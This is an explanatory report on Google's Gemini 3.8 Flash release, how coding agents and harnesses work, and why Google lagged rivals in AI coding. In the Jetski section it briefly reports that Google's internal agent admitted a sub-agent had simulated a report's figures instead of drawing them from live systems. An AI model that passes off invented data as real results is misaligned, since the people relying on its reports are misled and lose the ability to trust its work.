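# Gemini 3.8 Flash and Google's effort to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic in AI coding

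## What are Gemini 3.8 Flash, Jetski and coding agents?

Gemini 3.8 Flash is a large language model that Google released on 2 September 2026 and promoted as its best so far at reasoning and coding. The day before, the Wall Street Journal reported that Google engineers had tried the model, codenamed "Skimaki", in an internal coding tool called Jetski and preferred it to Anthropic's model Claude Opus. Gizmodo's *Right on Cue, Google Is Reportedly on the Verge of Shipping* relayed the story the same day and attributed it to anonymous insiders.

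The preference was news because Google had been seen as behind in AI coding for much of 2026. In May, Big Technology's *Does Google Have a Claude Code Counterpunch?* described two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, as products that had come to define their companies, and found that Google had yet to make similar inroads.

### How a coding agent fixes a bug

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop, reading files, running commands and building on its own output until it determines that the task is done. A language model on its own only turns text into more text, and early AI tools for programmers did little beyond that. A developer asked a question and pasted in the code the tool suggested. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) describes one software company's position in early 2024, when its editor extensions could answer questions and propose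 code but could not act on a developer's files, while newer products such as Devin and Cursor already worked as agents.

Suppose a programmer at an online shop types, "Customers who enter a discount code in small letters get no discount. Fix it." The model has not been given the shop's code, so it first outputs a request to search every file for the word "discount". A program on the programmer's computer runs the search and sends back the matching lines. The model picks the most likely file, requests its contents, and finds a line that compares what the customer typed with a stored list of codes, all in capitals. It then outputs an edit that converts the customer's text to capitals before the comparison.

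Next, the model asks to run the shop's tests, which are small programs that check whether the code still behaves as it should. One fails, and the error message shows that the new line crashes when a customer leaves the discount box empty, because there is no text to convert. The model adds a check for an empty box and requests the tests again. They all pass, so it writes a short summary instead of making another request, which ends the loop. The fix could still be wrong, because the tests may not cover the original complaint.

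Everything in this story apart from the model's text is the work of the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and memory. SiliconANGLE accurately described one of Google's harnesses as a collection of prompts, code files and other technical assets. *UnityBench-Mini3D* (2026), a benchmark for agents that build 3D games, lists tools in the harness of Antigravity, Google's public platform for coding with agents. They include tools for finding files by name, searching file contents, listing a folder, and checking on or stopping background tasks, as well as a timer that wakes the agent after a delay. Timers and background tasks wouldn't help with the discount bug, but they matter for long-horizon tasks, which take many dependent steps, such as building a feature across a large codebase.

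When Gemini 3.8 Flash needs a tool, it outputs a structured message, a "function call", with the tool's name and the details of the request. The harness, not the model, then does the work, such as reading or editing a file, and returns a "function response". Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* requires each response to have the same identifier and name as its call, and there must be as many responses as calls.

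The model also doesn't remember previous steps by itself, so the harness usually sends the whole history again each time. This raises the cost, because companies charge for models by the token, a unit of text that is often part of a word. If an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code and adds 2,000 at every step, the history is 28,000 tokens long by the tenth call, but the model has processed 190,000 tokens over the ten calls. Caching, which Gemini 3.8 Flash supports, reduces this cost by letting a developer reuse text that the model has already processed.

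The same model can score differently in different harnesses because the harness determines what information and tools the model has. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026), an observational study, reports differences in opposite directions for two Claude models. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 3.25 in a run inside Antigravity, and between 4.0 and 5.0 in five high-effort runs that used a design prompt from Antigravity but did not run natively in it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 4.0 inside Antigravity and 3.0 in each of three high-effort runs outside it. Single runs at settings that may not match cannot rank harnesses, but they are a good reason to check which harness produced any coding score.

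Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model thinks before and while it acts. Thinking here means writing out intermediate working, which uses tokens like any other output. With the discount bug, an agent at low effort might change the one line and stop. At high effort, it might think of the empty box before editing, look for other places in the code that compare discount codes, and run more tests. Google wrote in *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* that the new model "works harder" on complex tasks by taking extra reasoning steps and calling tools repeatedly, and that it might use more tokens, especially at higher effort.

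More effort usually helps, and it improves first-try reliability, according to the observational study's title. But in that study, one run of Gemini 3.1 Pro in Antigravity averaged only 2.0 at the high effort setting, while another averaged 3.0 at the low setting.

### Flash, Pro and the specification

Google sells its Gemini models in different sizes. Pro is the large flagship, and Flash is smaller, faster and cheaper. Google Cloud places Flash between Pro, which is for deep reasoning, and Flash-Lite, a lighter line for handling large volumes of requests. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) is therefore not quite right in calling Flash the smallest of the models Google produces.

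The number in a model's name indicates its generation, not its size. In early September 2026, the newest Pro model available to developers was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was still labelled a preview. Gemini 3.5 Pro, which Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai had promised for June, had not been released, so Google's best coding model was one from its cheaper line.

Google built 3.8 Flash on Gemini 3.7 Flash, released only three weeks earlier, and kept the same introductory price per token. The specification below combines Google's developer page, *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, with the model card from its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026). A model card summarizes a model's properties and limits.

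| Property | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|
| Release date | 2 September 2026 |
| Input | Text, images, audio, video and PDF files |
| Context window (input limit) | 1,048,576 tokens |
| Output | Text only, up to 65,536 tokens |
| Thinking levels | Low, medium (the default) and high |
| Knowledge cutoff | March 2026 in some domains, January 2025 in others |

The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once. A million tokens is about 750,000 English words, by the common rule of thumb of three-quarters of a word per token. That is enough for a sizeable codebase along with the history of an agent's work on it. The output limit applies to a single reply, and an agent can spread a large piece of work over hundreds of replies. Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.1 Pro have the same context window and output limit as 3.8 Flash, so neither limit explains why 3.8 Flash would write better software.

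"Thinking levels" is Google's name for reasoning effort. Some earlier Gemini models also had a "minimal" level, but setting it on 3.8 Flash returns an error. A company may publish test scores from the high setting, while developers who don't change the default get medium, so their results may differ.

The knowledge cutoff also affects the code a model writes. A model that learned nothing about a programming library after January 2025 will write code for an old version of it unless the harness lets it look up the current documentation. Antigravity's harness has a tool for reading web pages.

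Developers could use the model from the first day in Antigravity and through the Gemini API, which lets other companies' software call it. Businesses could use it in Gemini Enterprise. Among consumers, only subscribers to Google's paid AI Pro and Ultra plans had access, through the Gemini app, AI Mode in Google Search and Google Sheets. A cybersecurity variant was available only to vetted defenders.

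### Jetski and Antigravity

Jetski is the coding tool that Google's own engineers use. 404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks* describes a May 2026 screenshot from an internal message board, in which an employee asked Jetski where the figures in a report came from. Jetski replied that a "secondary sub-agent", a helper started by the main agent, had simulated the numbers instead of taking them from live systems. The post collected more than 400 upvotes. Google had already been pushing the tool hard. In April, Android Authority's *Skeptical of AI-coded software?* (2026) relayed a report that the company was tracking which employees used it most.

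Antigravity is the tool that everyone else can use. Google (2025) introduced it in November 2025 as a platform on which agents plan, carry out and check work across a programmer's editor, terminal and browser. It grew out of a $2.4 billion deal for the staff and technology of Windsurf, a startup that made an AI code editor. *The Role Specialization Model (RSM)* (2026), a case study that used Antigravity with the older Gemini 3 Flash, identifies Antigravity's distinctive feature as a built-in manager for agents that create files, move through folders, run tests and update code.

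In May 2026 Google released Antigravity 2.0, a separate application built around conversations with agents instead of an editor. Gergely (2026), in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, thought it resembled a clone of the Codex desktop app and called the upgrade rushed. 9to5Google saw the launch as an attempt to make Antigravity the single brand for all of Google's coding harnesses. The name now covers an application, a command-line tool and, according to Google Cloud's *AI developer tools overview*, extensions for other companies' editors. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick*, Kilpatrick described Antigravity as becoming a common thread through Google's products in general, as Gemini had before it.

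*Gemini 4新模型曝光！内部口碑直逼Opus 5.5，谷歌已实现RSI？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, says Jetski is another name for Antigravity. It gives no source for this, and elsewhere it describes Jetski only as an internal coding environment.

Google described its internal coding tools in two statements in April 2026, but neither mentions Jetski. The first was a reply on the company's behalf to a post that compared Google's adoption of AI with that of a tractor maker. It said that Google's staff had "our own versions" of Antigravity and of Gemini CLI, an older command-line tool (Willison, 2026). In the second, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that Google would unite its internal coding tools under Antigravity in the coming weeks, according to *Google’s internal politics leave it playing catch-up on AI coding* (2026), the Bloomberg story as republished by The Star.

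Jetski is most likely Google's in-house version of Antigravity, or had become so by the summer, though this is inferred. The two may still differ greatly, since an internal tool may connect to code and systems that no customer has. The engineers who preferred Skimaki were judging a model inside a harness that outsiders could not try.

### The rivals, and three meanings of "behind"

Shao compared Gemini 3.8 Flash with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but Android Authority's *Gemini 3.8 Flash could land any day now* (2026) noted that the Journal's report did not specify which version of Opus the engineers meant. Anthropic also sold Claude Fable 5.1. Android Authority found the Fable line among the ten best models on one coding leaderboard, where Gemini 3.7 Flash ranked seventeenth. OpenAI's entry in the top ten was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the company had not yet released Astra, a more powerful model.

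Claude Code is Anthropic's harness for its Claude models, and Codex is OpenAI's equivalent. Unnamed current and former employees and executives told Bloomberg that some of Google's engineers preferred Claude Code.

When people say Google is "behind" OpenAI and Anthropic in coding, they may mean its models' ability, the cost of the work, or how many developers use its tools. Benchmarks measure ability by giving an agent a fixed set of tasks and checking the results. The pass rate is the share of attempts that pass those checks. On DeepSWE v1.1, which tests whether an agent can turn a short request into a working change in an existing codebase, Shao reported pass rates of about 74% for both Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort and Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort. But in the same week, Gemini 3.8 Flash ranked only tenth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a broader measure, so the size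 of a gap in ability depends a good deal on the test.

The cost per task, which is the average charge for one attempt, is a better measure of a model's cost than the price per token, because one model may need many more tokens than another to finish the same job. On DeepSWE, Gemini took more steps and wrote more tokens than Opus, but averaged $2.36 a task against Opus's $11.84.

Usage is the hardest of these to change with a new model. Developers choose an agent partly for its model, but also based on its harness, what their employer allows and what they already know. Keith Zhai, co-founder of the startup TinyFish, told Bloomberg in April that many engineers in Silicon Valley switched between Claude Code and Codex to see which gave the better result, and that Google often wasn't considered.

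## What did Google engineers reportedly say about the model, and how much does it show?

The Wall Street Journal published its story behind a paywall, and word of the engineers' preference spread through other outlets' summaries. Gizmodo's was the most detailed. It said that the Journal's anonymous Google insiders praised the model's "significantly upgraded coding capabilities" and described tests of "Skimaki" in Jetski, and that the Journal expected a release as early as the next day. Gizmodo's comparison with Anthropic is half a sentence long: "apparently coders say they like it better than Anthropic's Claude Opus."

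On the morning of the release, Android Authority wrote that "Google's engineers" had found the model better than Opus in internal testing. The next day, Shao wrote in Fortune about several other details from the Journal, including Google's reason for discarding its candidates for Gemini 3.5 Pro, but did not mention the engineers' reported preference for the model over Opus.

| Detail | Gizmodo, 1 September | Android Authority, 2 September | Shao, 3 September |
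|---|---|---|---|
| Codename | Skimaki | None | None |
| Place of testing | Jetski | Internal testing, no tool named | None |
| Who preferred the model | "Coders" | "Google's engineers" | No mention |
| Preferred to | Claude Opus | Opus, "unspecified version" | No mention |
| Release | As early as 2 September | As soon as 2 September | Confirms 2 September |

Gizmodo's "coders" could mean five people on one team, while Android Authority's "Google's engineers" sounds like the workforce. Android Authority's wording also suggests that someone tested the model and recorded the result, whereas Gizmodo reports only that coders liked it better, which they could do for no reason they could defend. Both outlets were summarizing the same story, so Android Authority's firmer wording isn't further evidence, and Gizmodo's is safer to rely on.

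The Journal itself may have been cautious. Android Authority's link to the Journal's story contains the words "new google ai model said to narrow gap on coding ability", which suggests Google was still behind. The engineers' reported preference for Skimaki over Opus is compatible with this, because Opus wasn't Anthropic's strongest model. They could still have found Claude Fable 5.1 well ahead of Skimaki.

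### What the accounts leave out

None of these three accounts gives the number of engineers. Google is large enough that a reporter could probably find a few people there who prefer almost any given model. Other reporters covering Google's AI work did give the number of their sources. A Bloomberg report that summer about Gemini's weak coding drew on 10 current and former employees, according to The Next Web's *Google’s next Gemini Pro is months behind schedule*. Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) drew on half a dozen current and former Google DeepMind employees.

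The tasks the engineers gave the model are also unreported. A model can be pleasant to use for small edits but bad at moving a large service to a new database, and an engineer trying out an unreleased model may well give it small jobs. The version of Opus matters too, because "Claude Opus" could mean Opus 4.6 or Opus 5, and only a preference over the newer one would show that Google had caught up with the Opus line as of September.

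It is also unclear from the accounts which harness each model ran in. If engineers used Skimaki in Jetski and Claude in Claude Code, they were comparing two products, and Jetski's connections to Google's own systems might have determined the result. If both models ran in Jetski, Claude was running in a harness that Google had built with Gemini in mind. MindStudio's *Gemini 3.8 Flash Tested* reports that the quality of the model's output varies greatly from one harness to another, though this is a vendor's blog post and so fairly weak evidence.

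The engineers could also have guessed that the model was Google's, despite its codename, Skimaki, because they tried it in Google's internal tool. The build they tried may not have been identical to the one Google released.

Google's launch post doesn't fill any of these gaps, and it doesn't mention what the company's engineers preferred. Its general claim, that 3.8 Flash often approached the performance of more expensive frontier models, is more modest than the one in the press. The post does give results from Google's own teams for the cybersecurity variant. The Chrome Security team found that it produced 2.6 times more correct patches for Chrome vulnerabilities than the best commercial models. Another team used it to find a critical vulnerability in under two hours, though such research usually takes months.

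The Chrome comparison also has gaps, since Google didn't name the rival models or say how many vulnerabilities there were. But a second team could recount the correct patches. Google was evidently willing to publish internal comparisons in September, yet it published none for ordinary coding. That doesn't mean none existed, because a company has reasons not to advertise how much its staff use a competitor's product.

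### Who was in a position to compare?

An engineer who works in a codebase every day is a good judge of a coding agent, because they know which shortcuts will cause trouble in six months and will have to work with the result. By 2026, Google's engineers also had plenty of practice reviewing AI-generated code. Android Authority cites a statement by Pichai that AI generated 75% of the company's new code and engineers approved it.

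Some of the engineers knew Claude well. Bloomberg reported in April, as quoted by Slashdot, that most Google staff needed an exception to use Claude Code, but that Google had given some DeepMind employees access to Claude. Shopifreaks' *Google DeepMind engineers are allowed to use Claude for coding* (2026) reports that several DeepMind engineers threatened to leave when someone proposed ending everyone's access. If engineers this attached to Claude preferred Skimaki, that would be good evidence for the model.

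DeepMind's engineers were best able to compare Skimaki with Claude, but DeepMind built Skimaki, and some of them may have worked on it. Most engineers elsewhere in Google did not help build it, but they had little recent experience with Claude. How much the preference shows depends heavily on which group the "coders" came from, and none of the three accounts identifies it.

The Journal's sources got the release date right, which is good evidence that they had inside knowledge but doesn't show that they were good judges of the model. If anything, someone who knows a launch date in advance is likely to be close to the launch and to want it to go well.

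Google needed good news. In July, Axios reported that poor morale was contributing to DeepMind's delayed releases, just as the company's cash flow had turned negative. The Next Web noted that shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell more than three percent on Bloomberg's report about Gemini's coding. In early August, Demis Hassabis stepped aside as DeepMind's chief executive, and Gizmodo thought the timing of the new model was "no accident". An insider could have given a misleading impression without lying, just by repeating the most enthusiastic comment they had heard that week.

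Loyalty probably matters less than it might seem, because Google's staff had been complaining to reporters for months. Novelty may matter more, because engineers know where a model fails after months of use but haven't yet found the failures of one they started using last week. Limited access to Claude could distort the comparison further. Someone with a small allowance would sensibly save Claude for the hardest problems, and would then see it fail more often than a model they used for everything.

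Skimaki may also have had an advantage on Google's own code. Google can train a model on its internal libraries and conventions, which Anthropic can't, though none of the three accounts indicates that it did so here. If engineers preferred Skimaki for this reason, the advantage would be real for Google, but a customer with a different codebase wouldn't get the same benefit.

Events later in September suggest that engineers across Google did not generally prefer 3.8 Flash to Claude Opus 5. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Google Lets Engineers Use Claude for Coding as Gemini Remains the Default* that Google widened its engineers' access to Opus 5, subject to quotas. According to 凤凰网's *谷歌调整内部政策，允许全体工程师使用Anthropic Claude* (2026), a Chinese summary of Business Insider's reporting, some employees were still frustrated by Gemini's limits after the release of 3.8 Flash. Google would have had little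 reason to expand access to Opus if nearly everyone had preferred the new model. However, Google's spokesperson described the outside models as being for specialized work, so engineers might still have preferred Gemini for routine jobs.

Insiders can also disagree about a single model. At the end of September, Bloomberg reported that some employees found the newly released Gemini 4 weaker in real use than on benchmarks, according to *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (Schoon, 2026). But one employee told Bloomberg that people inside Google broadly agreed the model was at the frontier, according to *追求“跑分”但“实测”平平，谷歌“新旗舰”Gemini 4被内部员工质疑* (鲍). A reporter who had spoken only to that employee would have written a story much like the one about Skimaki.

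My reading of all this would be too strong if it dismissed the preference altogether.

Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 passed about the same share of tasks on the DeepSWE benchmark, and Shao noted that their error ranges overlapped, so it would not be surprising if some engineers preferred either one. Some engineers probably did prefer Skimaki for the work they gave it, but it is unclear how many, and anonymous comments can't show whether their colleagues would have agreed.

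### A blind paired comparison

Google could answer this question by having engineers judge both models' work on the same tasks without knowing which model did what. The tasks should be real work that engineers already need done. Half could come from Google's codebase and half from outside projects, which would show any advantage Gemini has on Google's own code.

For each task, both models would start from the same copy of the code, with the same instructions, tools and harness. The organizers would record the exact version of Opus and each model's reasoning effort. They would remove names and other identifying details, put the two results in random order, and show them only once both were ready, because speed alone might identify a Flash model. The engineer responsible for the code would choose the change they would rather accept, or declare a tie.

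Afterwards, each engineer would guess which model had written which change. If they guessed right much more than half the time, the blinding failed. The organizers should also fix the number of comparisons in advance, so that nobody can stop the experiment when the results happen to look good.

The number matters a great deal, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 20 engineers each make one comparison, with no ties, and 13 prefer Skimaki. That is 65%, which sounds like a clear win. But if there were no real preference, each choice would be like a coin toss, and the chance of 13 or more choices for Skimaki would be:

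P = [C(20,13) + C(20,14) + … + C(20,20)] / 2²⁰ = 137,980 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.13

Here C(20,13) is the number of ways to pick 13 engineers out of 20, and 2²⁰ is the number of possible outcomes for the whole group. So a result at least this good for Skimaki would happen by luck about 13% of the time. If 130 of 200 engineers preferred Skimaki, the share would still be 65%, but a result at least that good would happen by luck only about once in 75,000 tries.

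Anonymous sourcing makes the small sample even less reliable, because an insider can choose which team to describe. If ten separate teams of 20 tried the model, again with no real preference, the chance that at least one team would have 13 or more votes for Skimaki is 1 − 0.87¹⁰, or about 76%. An insider could then truthfully tell a reporter about the keenest team, but the story would be almost no evidence that engineers preferred the model.

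A large sample doesn't remove bias, however. Suppose the 200 engineers know which model is which, and 60 of them would choose Google's model whatever it produced. If the other 140 split evenly, Skimaki gets 60 + 70 = 130 votes, the same total as before. A statistical test can rule out luck as the explanation, but removing this bias requires hiding which model produced each answer.

One comparison from each of 200 engineers is better evidence than 20 from each of ten, because one person's tastes carry over from task to task. If the judgments are independent, about 200 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting a true 60–40 preference at the usual 5% significance level. A company with Google's staff could collect that many fairly easily.

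### What a preference measures that a pass rate doesn't

Even a perfect blind comparison wouldn't replace benchmarks, because preferences and pass rates measure different things. For example, one change might alter three lines in the style of the surrounding code, while another rewrites 400 lines that a colleague then has to review. If both pass a benchmark's tests, they count equally toward the pass rate, but an engineer would care about the difference.

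The pass rate also ignores how much correction a failed attempt needs. In another invented example, model A passes 70% of the time, and each failure takes 10 minutes to fix. Model B passes 74% of the time, but each failure takes 30 minutes to fix. Per task, the engineer spends an average of 3 minutes correcting A (0.30 × 10) and almost 8 minutes correcting B (0.26 × 30). The engineer could reasonably prefer A even though B has the higher pass rate.

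Speed may have been a large part of Skimaki's appeal, since Google designs Flash models to be fast. An engineer can stay with a problem during a 40-second wait but will turn to something else during a ten-minute one. However, the extra steps and tokens that 3.8 Flash needed on DeepSWE use up some of the time its speed saves. The blind comparison described above would be designed to hide speed, so Google would need to time the work separately, from the first request to the accepted change.

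Engineers can also miss faults when they judge code by impression. A model can quickly write a short, tidy change that still breaks something nobody checks until a customer complains. Someone who compares two changes for a few minutes may well choose the one with the hidden fault, which good tests would have caught.

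## Why did Google fall behind in AI coding?

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the model outperformed all its rivals and pushed OpenAI to declare a "code red", an internal emergency. But in August 2026 Micah Hill-Smith, chief executive of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that Google's strongest released model ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories on his firm's general index. He also said that Google lagged significantly on tests of coding agents.

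Gemini 3 led on a range of benchmarks, but Anthropic and OpenAI then released new models and concentrated on selling them to businesses as tools for writing and debugging code. Bloomberg's April report, as republished by The Star, attributes much of their momentum in early 2026 to that focus. Google had no clear product for a company that wanted an agent to work in its codebase.

### Why coding was worth winning

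Keith Zhai, the startup founder who said that Google often wasn't considered, told Bloomberg that coding was "the single easiest way to actually make money". This is probably partly because coding agents use so many tokens. Asking a chatbot a question uses a few hundred, whereas an agent that resends a growing history at every step can use hundreds of thousands on one bug. Programmers are also expensive, so a business may gladly pay several dollars for a task that would take one of them an afternoon.

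Coding also produces training data. Raj Gajwani, a former Google executive, told Bloomberg that the company that wins at coding one year gets the raw data it needs to have the best model the next. When an agent fixes a bug, the session leaves a record of the request, the files the agent opened, the tests that failed and whether the programmer kept the change. Such records suit reinforcement learning, in which developers adjust a model towards the attempts at a task that score well, because a passed test or a rejected edit can serve as a score. The advantage is limited, since business contracts often forbid a supplier to train on the customer's code, and a laboratory can also write its own practice tasks.

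Coding agents then turned out to be useful for other work. Nolan gives the example of Anthropic's Cowork, which uses the same underlying technology as Claude Code to organize files and draft documents for people who don't program. A company without a good coding agent in 2025 was therefore late to a much larger market in 2026.

### Search and chat came first

Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that Google's flagship model was late because the company had failed to prioritize coding. One of them dated the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was busy protecting its search traffic and trying to beat OpenAI at chat. "They dropped the ball a little bit," the engineer said. A DeepMind employee who had worked on training models gave Axios almost the same explanation in July. That employee and the engineer may be the same person, since neither outlet identifies its source.

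Reuters' reporting also supports this explanation. For *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, Cai (2026) interviewed seven people who knew about Gemini's development. Two said that disagreements between Gemini's many project leaders and a shortage of computing capacity had left fewer resources for coding. This is the best-supported of the reported causes because Fortune, Axios and Reuters each did their own interviews. Much of the other coverage only repeats Bloomberg's two reports, so the number of headlines is a poor guide to how many people made a claim.

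Google declined to comment on the claims in Cai's story, but its spokesperson acknowledged to Nolan that the company needed to improve in coding and agentic capabilities, and said its teams were focused on that.

The decision was easier to defend at the time than it is in hindsight. Search advertising funds much of Google's work, and ChatGPT seemed to threaten it directly, while coding tools seemed to be a product for specialists. But the engineer who dated the mistake to 2025 said that months pass before a company notices such a mistake, and that the effort to catch up then becomes political.

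### A shortage of computing power

Google designs its own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units or TPUs, and rents computing power to other companies, but its own AI researchers have had to wait for access. Bloomberg Law's *Google's Own AI Researchers Jockey for Access to Its Computing* (2026) attributes the shortage to the success of this business, which included deals to share chips with companies including Anthropic and Meta. The shortage also affected customers. *Google Restricts Meta's Access to Gemini AI Models* relays a Financial Times report that Google told Meta around March 2026 that it couldn't supply all the Gemini capacity Meta wanted.

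Google's researchers need chips to train and test a better coding model, and its engineers need them to run the current one. A former employee told Bloomberg in April that engineers who tried Google's internal coding tools often hit capacity limits. An engineer who hits a limit halfway through a task will probably finish it by hand, so Google doesn't learn how its agent would have handled the rest.

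Google almost certainly had a shortage of TPUs, since Pichai told Wall Street analysts in July that the company would keep expanding its infrastructure to ease constraints on them. The evidence that this affected its coding work is weaker and comes mainly from the two people who spoke to Cai. The shortage also can't explain the gap in ability by itself, because Anthropic ran partly on chips from Google. The way Google divided its computing capacity must have mattered at least as much as the total amount.

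### Six products from several divisions

By April, Google was offering Gemini's coding abilities through half a dozen products with different branding.

| Product | What it is |
|---|---|
| Antigravity | A platform for coding with agents |
| Gemini Code Assist | An assistant that works inside code editors |
| Gemini CLI | An agent that runs in a command-line window |
| AI Studio | A website for trying Gemini models and building with them |
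| Firebase Studio | A browser workspace for building apps |
| Jules | An agent that works on a project in the background |

Bloomberg's list is incomplete. Li's *Gemini 3.5 Pro delays due to coding performance* also counts Vertex, which belongs to Google Cloud, and Android Studio, the Android team's tool for writing phone apps.

The products overlapped because different parts of Google built them. A single Bloomberg source named five divisions that were each pursuing AI coding in their own way: DeepMind, Google Cloud, Google Core, Google Labs and Android. Bloomberg reported again in July that Cloud, DeepMind and Android were building separate tools, and The Next Web reported that this internal competition slowed progress.

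Kathy Korevec, who oversaw Jules, left for OpenAI in April and criticized this arrangement under her own name. She wrote on X that capable teams at Google had often duplicated one another's work, and she blamed the company's systems, not a lack of talent. Some caution is reasonable because she had just joined a competitor, but she had run one of the six products and her account agrees with the anonymous ones.

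Google responded to having several products by starting to combine its internal tools under Antigravity. Bloomberg acknowledged in April, however, that having several products gives a company more chances to find one that customers like.

Fragmentation explains Google's lag in usage better than its lag in model ability. A developer who has to choose among six Google tools may well pick Claude Code instead, and no single Google team had the resources to make its product the obvious choice. Fragmentation hurt the model only indirectly, because people building a fourth or fifth interface weren't improving Gemini itself.

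Coordination also slowed releases, according to four of Cai's sources. 杨's *谷歌大跌5%！报道：Gemini旗舰模型发布延期，编程能力提升不及预期*, a Chinese account of Bloomberg's July report, says every launch involves many layers of stakeholders because Google wants to fit each model into Search, Maps, YouTube and other products. Former employees compared the effort to boiling an ocean. A commentary in Advisor Perspectives (2026) goes further and says Google's problem was red tape, not its technology.

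Bureaucracy alone does not explain why Google fell behind. Google released four Flash models in 106 days in 2026, so its bureaucracy evidently didn't stop it from shipping small models quickly. The flagship was late in large part because of a technical problem, as it didn't write code as well as Google wanted.

### Who should write Google's code?

Some Google engineers believed that people should write important code themselves. Former employees said in July that this resistance, along with competing factions, had hampered co-founder Sergey Brin's efforts to speed up AI coding. In April, former employees had told Bloomberg about a clash between AI researchers who wanted to move as fast as possible and senior engineers with exacting standards for code quality.

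The senior engineers had reason to keep the hard work for themselves, since Google's software serves billions of people and reviewers miss some faults. But a company can't learn where its agent fails unless its engineers use it on hard work. Google replied that AI already generated most of its new code, with engineers approving it.

杨 reports that when Google first introduced Gemini internally, it also restricted employees from using the model to write or analyze code, because proprietary code might leak into the training data. The worry was reasonable, since models can sometimes reproduce their training text, and outsiders might have extracted pieces of Google's private software that way. Google later relaxed the rule, but by then it had missed many chances to experiment. 杨 doesn't say who imposed the restriction or how long it lasted, so it is hard to judge how much it contributed to Google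 falling behind.

### The departures

Google lost several people who mattered to Gemini. In one week of June 2026, Noam Shazeer, one of the model's leaders, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis, left for Anthropic. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who both played key roles in building Gemini, also went to Anthropic. Brian Saluzzo, an executive who oversaw efforts to promote AI coding among Google's staff, had left by April.

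Google was already behind when Jumper and Shazeer left, so these departures probably didn't start the problem. Former employees told Bloomberg that frustration with Google's position was one reason people were leaving. But the exits probably made catching up harder. One person told Bloomberg that Jumper had been working on AI coding in April, so Anthropic may have hired him away from the effort meant to compete with it.

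Frustration was one of several reasons employees left Google. Employees told Nolan that rivals were poaching aggressively and that some colleagues wanted shares in labs that were about to go public. Several people said publicly that they had resigned over Google's deal with the Pentagon, which was unrelated to coding.

Google disputes that it has a retention problem. It told Axios that it was losing AI staff at a lower rate in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and that more than 90% of people offered an AI job there accepted. Both claims could be true and Google could still have a retention problem, because an attrition rate gives the loss of a Gemini leader the same weight as the loss of a new graduate.

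### The dispute over Claude

Google banned most of its employees, including most of its engineers, from using Claude Code and Codex, which were ahead of Google's own tools. It did so because of security concerns, since a coding agent has to send the code it is working on to the company that runs the model. One former employee told Bloomberg that staff could ask for an exception if they had a business case.

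Most Google employees could only use Gemini for coding, but three former employees said that teams at DeepMind used Claude Code, including teams working on Gemini itself, internal applications and open-source models. DeepMind's engineers thought the latest Claude models outperformed similar Gemini ones, according to a report by The Information relayed by Android Authority.

This caused friction, especially because managers were pressing everyone to use AI. According to Shopifreaks, Google tied AI use to performance reviews, so an engineer outside DeepMind could get a worse review for avoiding a tool that DeepMind's own staff preferred not to use. Employees asked for equal access, and one proposed solution was to take Claude away from everybody. DeepMind engineers then reportedly threatened to leave.

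The quarrel became public on 13 April, when Steve Yegge, a programmer and former Google engineer, described a conversation with a friend who had been a technical director at Google for about 20 years. His post, which Willison quotes, compared Google with a tractor maker. Yegge claimed that about 20% of Google's engineers used agents heavily, 20% refused to use AI, and 60% still worked with chat-style tools. He thought most of the industry looked like this, so his complaint was that Google had become ordinary. He blamed a long hiring freeze across the industry, which he said meant nobody was joining from outside to tell Google's engineers how far behind they were.

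Google officially replied that more than 40,000 of its software engineers used agentic coding every week. Demis Hassabis called the post "completely false and just pure clickbait" and suggested that Yegge's friend "do some actual work". A week later, Yegge wrote that employees from several parts of Google had contacted him anonymously to support his account, and that some feared exposure.

The official reply doesn't refute Yegge, because its count of weekly users includes engineers who ask an agent for one small edit as well as those who run several agents all day. Yegge's percentages are also weak evidence, because they came from a single friend, and the people who wrote to him afterwards were self-selected. Hassabis's reply contained no figures and fits poorly with reports that his own laboratory relied on Claude.

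The ban may have helped cause the gap, because engineers who never use a competitor's product can easily underestimate it. But a ban also forces a company to use its own tool and so find its faults. Depending on a rival is also risky. Anthropic, for example, cut off OpenAI's access to its models in 2025. Bloomberg's sources said that Google's insistence on its own technology had complicated the push to catch up, not that it had caused the gap.

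Google relented in September, two weeks after it released 3.8 Flash, and opened Claude Opus 5 to engineers across the company. 凤凰网 reports that they could use it through Antigravity and that some high-priority projects already had access. Amazon had made a similar change earlier in the year. Google also had a financial interest in Anthropic's success, since it had announced plans to invest up to $40 billion in the company.

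### How Google lost Gemini 3.5 Pro

All of these problems affected Gemini 3.5 Pro. Google announced Gemini 3.5 Flash at its developer conference in May 2026 and promised the larger Pro model for June. According to Li, Google said on stage that Pro was "showing great improvements". Google missed the June date and another target date in mid-July.

On 16 July Bloomberg reported that Google was months behind schedule because it was trying to improve the model, particularly its coding. Google had missed its own public deadline by only about two weeks, but The Next Web notes that many people had expected the upgrade at the May conference, which would make it two months late. Cai's sources also described a two-month delay by August, and said that internal tests had shown the model behind its rivals in areas such as coding.

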